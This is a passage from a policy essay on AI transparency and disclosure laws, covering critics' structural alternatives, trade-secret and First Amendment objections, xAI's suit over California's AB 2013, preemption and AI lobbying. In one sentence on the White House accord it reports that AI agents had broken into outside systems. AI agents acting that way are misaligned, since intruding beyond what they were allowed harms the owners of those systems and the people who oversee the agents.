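Some critics think transparency rules do not address the main source of corporate power. Even if every auditor were independent and every researcher had full access, the companies they examined would still own the same data centres, hold the same data and control the same routes to customers. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, traces that power to a few firms' control of computing, data, skilled staff and the means of making money from AI. Even the newer developers depend on large, older companies. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

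Suppose a startup sells a chatbot for lawyers and rents computing power from a cloud company that sells a competing chatbot. A disclosure law might force the cloud company to reveal that it reserves its newest chips for its own product. The startup would then know why its chatbot was slower, but it would still have to rent from that company or spend months moving to another, which might do the same.

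### AI Now's objections to audits

The AI Now Institute argues in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits, impact assessments and duties to share data require a company to inspect, document or report something but prohibit nothing, so a rich company can pay to comply without changing what it does. It also objects that auditors tend to examine the software and ignore the business around it. An auditor might confirm that a program for monitoring warehouse workers is equally accurate for men and women, without asking whether the employer should monitor them so closely.

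AI Now also doubts that anyone can write a good audit standard for a very large platform. The EU's Digital Services Act covers "systemic risks", which lets auditors concentrate on the risks that embarrass the company least. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse to fit any template.

Much of the work of finding harm then falls on universities and community groups with little money. The company can still obstruct them by defining "researcher" narrowly, calling a request too burdensome or demanding to review the findings before publication. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. A regulator can fine a company for this sort of obstruction, as the EU did with X, but that doesn't fund the research.

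AI Now's most contestable claim is that procedural rules displace stronger ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan et al., 2025) gives the example of Washington State, where many campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition. The state instead passed a Microsoft-backed law with optional audits.

California's history gives AI Now's argument less support, because legislators there turned to disclosure only after the governor had vetoed the stronger SB 1047. The EU's AI Act requires a lot of documentation, but it also bans some practices outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited software that infers people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Disclosure rules clearly can displace stronger ones, but legislators can adopt both.

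AI Now supports disclosure. Brennan and colleagues call it "necessary, and urgent" but "far from enough", and want it to cover the whole supply chain. They feared that Congress would pass a weak transparency law and forbid states to go further. In a 2026 letter published by Check My Ads, AI Now and other groups asked the Senate's leaders to reject the Great American AI Act on similar grounds. The groups wanted a federal minimum that states could build on. This worry is more solid than the one about distraction, because legislators who spend a year on audits can still pass a ban the next year, but a state cannot do so once federal law has overridden it.

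Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told The Intercept in September 2026 that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. In Nature that month, she called for the independent oversight and meaningful penalties that airlines and banks already face. Supporters of inspection would agree with much of this.

### Why seeing may not lead to change

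In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that exposing a problem may not end it. Holding a company to account requires the power to make it change or penalize it, and information alone doesn't give anyone this power. Exposure may hurt a company that depends on its reputation, but data brokers, which trade in people's personal information, have carried on despite years of demands for openness. Ananny and Crawford conclude that transparency works only where somebody can act on what it reveals. Elsewhere it may make people more cynical, because they learn about an abuse and then watch it continue. *Transparent to whom* similarly argues that accountability depends on a critical audience.

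Ananny and Crawford also doubt that looking inside a model reveals enough. A working system includes the people who run it, the data they feed it and the rules they follow, and all of these change. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, engineers with complete access to the system could not locate the fault precisely.

Their conclusion follows from their premises, but the second premise understates how useful information can be. An attorney general who can punish false statements has no case until somebody obtains the truth, so a lack of evidence limits her power. Their argument does hold for the startup in the earlier example, which has no power to punish false statements.

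Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada object more narrowly to treating explanation as disclosure. A reader who gets an explanation depends on the company to choose what to tell her, and the company has a stake in her verdict, whereas she could judge an original document for herself. If the law accepts explanations as transparency, the company never has to open the system to inspection. Busuioc and her colleagues conclude that a duty to explain can protect secrecy while appearing to end it.

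In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not see the algorithm's inputs. As with refused loans, an accurate letter explaining the decision to each family could still have hidden the disproportionate flagging.

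Busuioc and her colleagues were criticising a draft of the AI Act that gave affected people no right to information. The final Act added Article 86, but it gives people only an explanation, so it is more an example of what they criticised than a remedy for it. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling addresses more of their complaint, because a court or regulator can examine the material the company wants to withhold.

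They disagree with Ananny and Crawford about the value of transparency itself. When a revelation changes nothing, they blame the courts, parliaments and regulators that failed to use it. They want more original documents made public because they expect journalists and scholars to read what most citizens won't. Their argument supports stronger disclosure rules and gives little support to the view that governments should focus on something else.

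That view is closer to Monika Zalnieriute's. Zalnieriute (2021), in *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, uses her title phrase for openness that draws attention away from a company's power. Zalnieriute, in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, a later chapter, develops the reasoning:

1. People judge whether an institution is fair largely by its procedures, as psychological research has found.
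2. A company can adopt new procedures without changing its business.
3. So a company can win public acceptance, and weaken the demand for stricter laws, while carrying on as before.

Abiri cites similar research as a reason to give people explanations, but Zalnieriute sees how a company could exploit it. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions about posts but not the company's broader policies or business model.

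Facebook voluntarily created and designed that board. The argument is weaker against a legal duty whose terms the company did not choose, although companies lobby over those terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Brennan and colleagues note that 15 months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. Zalnieriute's reasoning also applies to remedies other than transparency, since a weak antitrust settlement can reassure the public as effectively as a weak audit.

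### What the critics want instead

Most of the critics' alternatives change what companies may own or do. Merger control is the most familiar. If two firms in the same market have shares of a and b percent, their merger raises the Herfindahl index by

(a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab

In the earlier market, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a merger of the two smaller firms would add 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points and raise the index from 3,800 to 5,000. The 2023 American guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.

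A merger test based on market concentration misses many of the most important AI deals. When a cloud company buys a stake in a model developer, the two sell different things, so the concentration index doesn't change in either market. In a 2023 report, the AI Now Institute proposed that authorities try to predict abuses before approving a merger. It also proposed that the law ban some kinds of merger outright and require companies, which hold the evidence, to prove that they are not harming competition.

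Separation goes further by forbidding a company to run both a cloud and a model business. It would remove the cloud company's reason to favour its own chatbot over the startup's, but it would not reduce concentration in either market. If it also barred cloud companies from owning shares in independent developers, it could cut those developers off from their richest investors. Regulators sometimes prefer to restrict a company's behaviour rather than split it up. In December 2022 the European Commission accepted Amazon's commitments to stop using other sellers' data from its marketplace and to treat those sellers equally in its main sales box. Amazon kept both its marketplace and its own shop. A similar rule for clouds would be less disruptive than separation, but somebody would have to keep checking how the company allocated its chips.

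Interoperability rules would require services to work together, so that customers could move their data and software without rebuilding them. This would lower the switching costs that protect Nvidia and the cloud providers, but not the cost of building a rival data centre.

Liability would make developers pay for harm their systems cause, whatever documents they had published. Injured people would still need information, because they would have to show that the system caused their injury, and the company would usually hold the logs. AI Now's proposal to put the burden of proof on companies is partly meant to solve this problem. Companies would have to demonstrate compliance in advance, as makers of food and medicines do.

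A ban is easier to apply than a transparency requirement, because an inspector need only establish that an employer uses the banned product. AI Now wants to prohibit emotion recognition, particularly at work, and points to the American cities that banned facial recognition. Bans restrict what powerful companies do without making them smaller.

Zalnieriute also wants governments to tax AI companies and turn AI technologies into public utilities. Public computing centres could let universities train and test models without renting from Amazon or Microsoft. But governments would still have to buy chips, currently mostly from Nvidia, and might end up renting space from the same clouds. In *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, the antimonopoly group Open Markets Institute criticised a plan to spend $32 billion of public money on AI because nothing guaranteed that the money would not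 go to the same corporations.

These remedies have a poor record in Congress. Zalnieriute cites five bills that House members proposed in 2021 to restrain the largest technology companies. Among other things, the bills would have limited acquisitions, separated some businesses and required interoperability. Only the one that raised filing fees for large mergers became law.

### Whether structural remedies need disclosure first

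Defenders of transparency reply that nobody can design or win a break-up without evidence. *Artificial Power* itself supports this point. Brennan and colleagues argue that AI startups cannot reach enough customers without the large companies' infrastructure, and they use evidence that emerged in the US government's court case against Google, including OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser.

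The United States has moved from compelled information to a structural remedy before. In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate electric power companies, many of which belonged to a few giant holding companies. Over seven years the agency used its legal powers to obtain their records and showed that holding companies had overcharged the local firms they controlled and inflated the value of their assets. Congress then passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which generally limited each group to a single connected power system and forced the largest to break up. The investigation was only one cause. One of the biggest groups, Samuel Insull's, had collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors, and voters had elected a Congress willing to act.

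The Google search case shows that evidence strong enough to prove a company broke the law may not persuade a judge to break it up. The government obtained internal documents and testimony, and the trial revealed that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The government asked him to make Google sell Chrome. In September 2025 he refused, partly because he found that generative AI had brought new competition to search, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

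Investigators in both cases demanded records that the companies would never have chosen to publish, rather than depending on published reports. AI Now draws a similar distinction between broad audits and inspections that check whether a company complies with a specific law, such as the Australian competition regulator's case against the hotel search site Trivago. The court in that case learned that Trivago's algorithm often put a more expensive room in the top position when a cheaper one was available, partly because the booking site offering the more expensive room had paid more for clicks.

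Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, suggests how to connect disclosure to that kind of enforcement. She calls the link between transparency and accountability "tenuous" and proposes that a funded agency commission independent audits and impose substantial fines on companies and their leaders. The Open Markets Institute has both joined a court brief defending a California AI transparency law and called for a break-up in cloud computing in its report *Engineering the Cloud Commons*.

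How much evidence critics need depends on the remedy. Legislators can ban emotion recognition at work without seeing any company's files, if they think employers should never use it. To separate cloud businesses from model businesses, they would want to know who gets the newest chips, at what price, and which investors have a say in the decision. Safety frameworks and system cards don't provide this information. Among the new state laws on frontier models, New York's requirement for an ownership statement comes closest to providing it, but the state may keep the statements confidential.

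## The case against disclosure mandates

Some opponents share AI Now's suspicion that disclosure lets legislators look busy, but they want less disclosure rather than stronger measures. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, calls disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool" in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. Morgan points out that the government spends very little because it only designs the form. Companies pay to fill it in and face penalties for mistakes, and voters rarely notice the cost.

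### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. Unlike a patent owner, who can sue people who copy her invention, the owner of a trade secret loses the whole asset once it becomes public. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices, describes the company's training process as its "secret sauce".

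Suppose a developer spends $50 million on experiments and discovers that one archive of solved engineering problems greatly improves its model. A rival that sees the archive's name in a public summary can buy the same archive without paying for the failed experiments. Developers who expect this have less reason to experiment. Popular AI reports xAI's argument that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Courts have also treated training data as sensitive. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that let only the opposing side's lawyers see the data.

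xAI also makes a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets that a pesticide maker had given regulators under an explicit promise of confidentiality. xAI says that California's training-data law, AB 2013, takes its property in a similar way.

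But *Monsanto* also supports California's position. The Court found no taking of data that the company submitted after Congress warned in 1978 that regulators might disclose it. California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, so developers that have assembled datasets since then had a similar warning. xAI's claim is stronger for older data, because the law covers systems released as far back as 2022, when the industry had little reason to expect such a rule.

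xAI has also had trouble showing what it would lose. Judge Jesus Bernal, who heard its request to suspend the law, accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found the company's description of its own too abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Other developers have published their summaries, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, and so has xAI, which named only broad groups such as public internet data. A rival learns almost nothing from that. The objection would be much stronger against a duty detailed enough to help a novelist find her book, because the same detail would help a competitor.

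### Attackers and foreign competitors

Publication also informs criminals and foreign governments. If a company reports that its model helped novices make a pathogen, a terrorist learns which model to try. A detailed account of how the company protects its weights could help a thief steal them. According to Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI and geopolitics, developers also argue that people who obtained a model's weights could retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and that the source code of one system might expose flaws in others.

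Rivalry between the United States and China makes governments more receptive to these arguments. Tran cites an estimate that open-source models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months on standard tests. A developer that explained how it gained such a lead could shorten it.

The best reply is that the laws in force don't require anyone to publish weights or source code. California and New York also let developers remove details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity. Hospitals and governments that need to prepare can still use what remains, such as the fact that a model gave real help and that the company added safeguards. Attackers can often test a public model themselves.

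Tran also observes that the secrecy companies defend on safety grounds gives them a commercial advantage. That is a good reason to have someone else check the security argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is most persuasive for models that a company uses only internally. If the company announced that it had an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills, thieves would learn what to steal, and customers don't need that information to choose a product.

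### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's right to speak and its right to stay silent, so a company can challenge a law that makes it publish facts about its product. The result depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
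|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required factual statements in commercial speech, such as advertising | The statements are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial public interest, and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other rules on commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

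Disclosure laws usually survive the *Zauderer* test and rarely survive strict scrutiny.

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The state required such advertisements to warn that losing clients might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts customers need. Lower courts later relied on the decision to uphold cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat came from.

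In 2018 the Supreme Court made the *Zauderer* test harder to pass by refusing to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres. The Court reasoned that the notices concerned abortion, which is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies now argue that many other required statements are controversial too.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how this can defeat a transparency law. California required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. A lower court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The judges suggested that a state could make a platform publish its terms of service and existing policies. But California had gone further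 by making companies address politically charged subjects in categories the state had chosen.

The same court blocked a law requiring online services to report the risks they posed to children, because companies would have had to give opinions about harmful content. It also paused a requirement for narrative reports on climate risk but let a law on measured emissions go ahead, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit pauses SB 261 climate risk reporting*. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements.

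By that standard, the frontier safety laws look more vulnerable than AB 2013, which requires companies to disclose facts such as when they collected a dataset. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so a developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to take a side. California's best answer is that SB 53 mostly makes a company publish its own plan and test results. Those are closer to the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could demand.

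### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law's first deadline. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, while California defends the summaries as factual information about a product. xAI's most effective argument is that California's position has no obvious limit. If a state can demand any fact that might interest a customer, xAI asks, what would stop it from making Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin handbag, or Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' working hours?

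Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. His reasoning appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. Someone with a medical question, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He was inclined to see the required statements as purely factual, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that the summaries would be useless to every customer. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because later evidence might show that the summaries helped consumers little or that California had demanded more than it needed.

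Shen and colleagues found the largest developers' summaries too vague to protect copyright or personal data. xAI could use similar evidence to argue that California's law doesn't advance its purpose, but if the state demanded more detail, xAI could argue that the law went further than necessary.

Supporters of the law want the courts to use a more relaxed test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argues in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that laws which help accurate product information reach the public serve free speech. The *Zauderer* test also includes some of the limits that xAI says are missing, since it requires the information to be factual and the burden reasonable. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that strict scrutiny, the test xAI wants, could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including those unrelated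 to AI.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but a broad ruling on speech could also endanger SB 53. Such a ling would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, though companies there would cite it. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten fewer laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the state to win.

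The Supreme Court could change the rules for disclosure mandates in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a case about drug prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain price increases. It treated the reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and on 22 June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views. Morgan says the Court eventually takes 70–75% of the cases in which it makes such a request.

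### State laws and federal preemption

Each state can write its own definitions, deadlines and forms, and a large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. Many companies therefore want preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that passed them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

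The order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, a court or an agency authorized by Congress can override one, and Congress has never clearly given the communications regulator power over AI developers. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has also acted more directly, in court. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images. That law doesn't require disclosure, but the department could support a challenge to one that does.

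Congress has not passed a preemption law. The White House proposed a national framework in March 2026, and on 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

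The patchwork of state laws is currently less of a burden than the term suggests, at least for safety reports, because the three states' laws are so similar. Training-data rules could differ more, especially if other states require lists of individual works. But a single federal disclosure duty would fully resolve this objection, so the objection is about who should write the rules. If Congress froze state laws without creating such a duty, developers would avoid the patchwork because they would have few rules to follow.

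### Whether customers already reward openness

Another objection is that competition makes mandates unnecessary. xAI accepts in its brief that some companies will voluntarily reveal information when it helps them sell. Economists have a stronger version of this argument, in which even reluctant companies end up disclosing.

Suppose five chatbots give dangerous medical advice in 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% of a standard set of cases. If no developer publishes its result, customers can only assume the average, 6%, so the developers at 2% and 4% gain by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 8% for the other three, so the developer at 6% publishes too. The assumed average for the last two rises to 9%, the developer at 8% publishes, and everyone can tell that the one silent developer is the worst.

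Competition encourages disclosure only if customers notice when developers withhold test results, trust the results that are published and can compare them. Developers currently choose many of their own tests, which makes comparison difficult. Most people who might be harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease are not the developer's customers, so sales may not reflect their interests. In its complaint, xAI says customers are "far more interested" in how a product performs than in technical details about its data, according to the National Law Review. If that is right, competition gives developers little reason to disclose their data.

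### Doubts about the Federal Trade Commission

Some people who would accept a federal disclosure duty don't trust the agency that would write it. Neil Chilson, for example, is concerned about politicisation at the FTC. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that H.R. 8094 seemed designed more to create lawsuits than transparency. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes Adam Thierer's separate worry that incumbents often write the rules themselves.

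Congress could reduce the problem Chilson raises by writing a more detailed statute than H.R. 8094, leaving commissioners less to decide. But a detailed statute goes out of date quickly in this industry, and Congress is slow to amend one. Levine's objection is harder to address, because any disclosure that reveals wrongdoing may help somebody sue.

### Compromises

Legislators have made several concessions to developers. California and New York, for example, let them redact disclosures if they state their reasons, which answers much of the trade-secret and security objections. A redaction clause would probably also weaken xAI's takings claim against AB 2013, which has none. But companies can abuse such protections. Tran argues that they can invoke trade-secret protection under the EU's AI Act with very little evidence. Requiring written reasons helps only if somebody can check them, and Illinois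 comes closest to ensuring this because its auditors can read what a company has removed. Redaction also doesn't satisfy companies that object to being made to speak at all, since they still have to publish the rest.

Confidential filing better protects trade secrets and dangerous details, because competitors and attackers never receive the document. But it may create a new security risk, since one state office could hold sensitive reports from every leading developer. It also doesn't fully answer the speech objection. The Oregon case concerns reports to a state agency, although the state normally puts them online, and xAI maintains that the First Amendment also covers what a company must tell the government. Confidential filing doesn't reduce the number of states that want a report, though SB 53 partly addresses that problem by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal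 rule on incident reports.

Size thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but they don't protect the trade secrets of companies above the threshold, which may have the most valuable ones. AB 2013 has no threshold, and adding one would help startups but not xAI.

SB 53 gives developers credit for existing system cards, which reduces duplicated work. The credit also makes the duty look less burdensome in court, because a company that already publishes the information has little basis for calling that a burden. But it lets each developer keep its own format, which makes comparison harder. It also doesn't help a company that has published no system card and doesn't want to, and that company is the most likely to sue.

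## Which companies, industries and campaign groups back which rules

Few interested parties in the United States oppose every kind of disclosure. Most of the disagreement is about whether Congress or the states should write the rules, and whether companies should also face stronger requirements.

| Group | Supports | Opposes | Stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Published safety plans, confidential government testing, a national law | SB 1047 (OpenAI only) | Rules that match what they already do |
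| xAI | Confidential government testing, the safety part of the EU code | AB 2013 | Secrecy for its data sources |
| Leading the Future, a political network that AI investors fund | One light national rulebook | Separate state laws | Lower costs for the companies its donors own |
| TechNet, a trade body | Federal transparency rules | Different rules in each state | One set of forms |
| Safety and consumer groups | Binding standards, compulsory independent audits | Federal laws that override stronger state ones | Evidence for their campaigns |
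| Writers and performers | Disclosure of training data | Secret use of their work | Licence fees, evidence for lawsuits |
| State attorneys general | Federal oversight of testing, public findings about incidents | Federal laws that override state ones | Continued power to enforce their own laws |
| America First Policy Institute | Published design choices, safety plans and test results | Government control of a model's values | Evidence of political bias |

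### Frontier developers

OpenAI, Google and Meta all argued against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic criticised an early version but, after legislators amended it, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047. His company xAI later sued over AB 2013.

SB 53 required much less of developers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to let the federal government test its models, both of which OpenAI had done. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and asked Congress for a national law.

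Legislators had compromised at least as much as the companies that appeared to change their minds. California dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and New York sharply cut the RAISE Act's fines.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of the EU's voluntary AI code, and Meta refused to sign it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright, which is consistent with its later objection to describing its training data.

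Developers have also agreed to show their models to officials in confidence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let a federal centre test models before release.

Public support for H.R. 8094, the federal transparency bill, has come mostly from groups other than AI developers. The announcement from Rep. Don Beyer's office, *Beyer, Lawler, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, lists endorsements from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the charity Mental Health America, but none from a developer. However, Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he had talked to developers while drafting the bill and tried to "minimize objections".

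### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a summer in which several companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised to set up internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check them. A committee of the company's board would review the auditors' reports.

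The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the one-page document only "a start". The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The public would learn nothing from any of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe. Some of the companies had already taken or promised similar measures, and the accord's auditors report to the board of the company they are examining. Illinois, by contrast, will require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report.

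The accord also prompted fears of monopoly, though the evidence for them is thin. In *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, Chen (2026) writes that critics were already calling it a "moat", a barrier that keeps new competitors out, but doesn't name any of them. Chen argues that a laboratory with 40 people could not staff the audits and paperwork that a company with thousands of engineers can, and that neither the accord nor the bills in Congress appear to adjust the duties to a company's size. Chen is wrong about H.R. 8094, which gives small and new businesses a grace period.

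Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the unpublished federal testing framework that large companies agreed to in August. A laboratory can't tell whether its next model will cross the framework's thresholds if it can't read them.

Some AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". A joint slowdown might well make AI safer, but it would also let competitors agree on how fast to improve their products, which antitrust law normally forbids.

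### Investors and trade bodies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, fought SB 1047, arguing that it would hurt start-ups. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53 even though it mostly required companies to publish information.

TechNet told Bloomberg Government that its members support federal transparency rules that build public trust and speed up innovation. That commits them to very little, since each member can decide for itself whether a particular bill would slow innovation. Credo AI, a start-up that helps businesses adopt AI responsibly and would probably gain customers from compulsory disclosure, was more supportive, calling H.R. 8094 a "positive addition" to a national framework.

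### Spending on the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs took their dispute over AI rules into the congressional elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

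The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went towards elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races. By Sledge's count, the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on one Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Stan gives slightly higher figures for that race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in his favour. Bores lost in June despite Public First's larger spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had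 also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, but Republicans did badly everywhere, so the AI money may have made little difference. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

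Some of Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### What the public thinks

Polls find widespread distrust of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Bloomberg Government, 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI only sometimes or hardly ever. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own health care, and a British survey in which 72% said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

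The British result shows support for rules, but none of these figures measures support for disclosure specifically. Someone who distrusts AI companies may want them to publish their test results, or may prefer a ban because they expect the results to be misleading. The clearest votes on AI in November 2026 were about data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### Campaign groups, creators and unions

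Twenty organisations signed the letter that reached the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026. They included groups focused on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, and consumer and civic groups, such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed too, as did Bores and four other individuals, most of them AI researchers.

The signatories asked that the government set and enforce safety standards and require independent audits. They also wanted Congress to let states go further than federal law. They welcomed the companies' voluntary disclosures but did not want to rely on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Bloomberg Government that transparency should be "foundational" to a national framework and that people shouldn't treat it as an extra burden on companies.

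Creators' groups care most about training data, and many of them endorsed the CLEAR Act. SAG-AFTRA supported H.R. 8094, which requires a summary of training data, but the union also urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which had nothing to do with copyright. The California Labor Federation wanted training data disclosed for the sake of workers in general, not just artists.

### State attorneys general and conservatives

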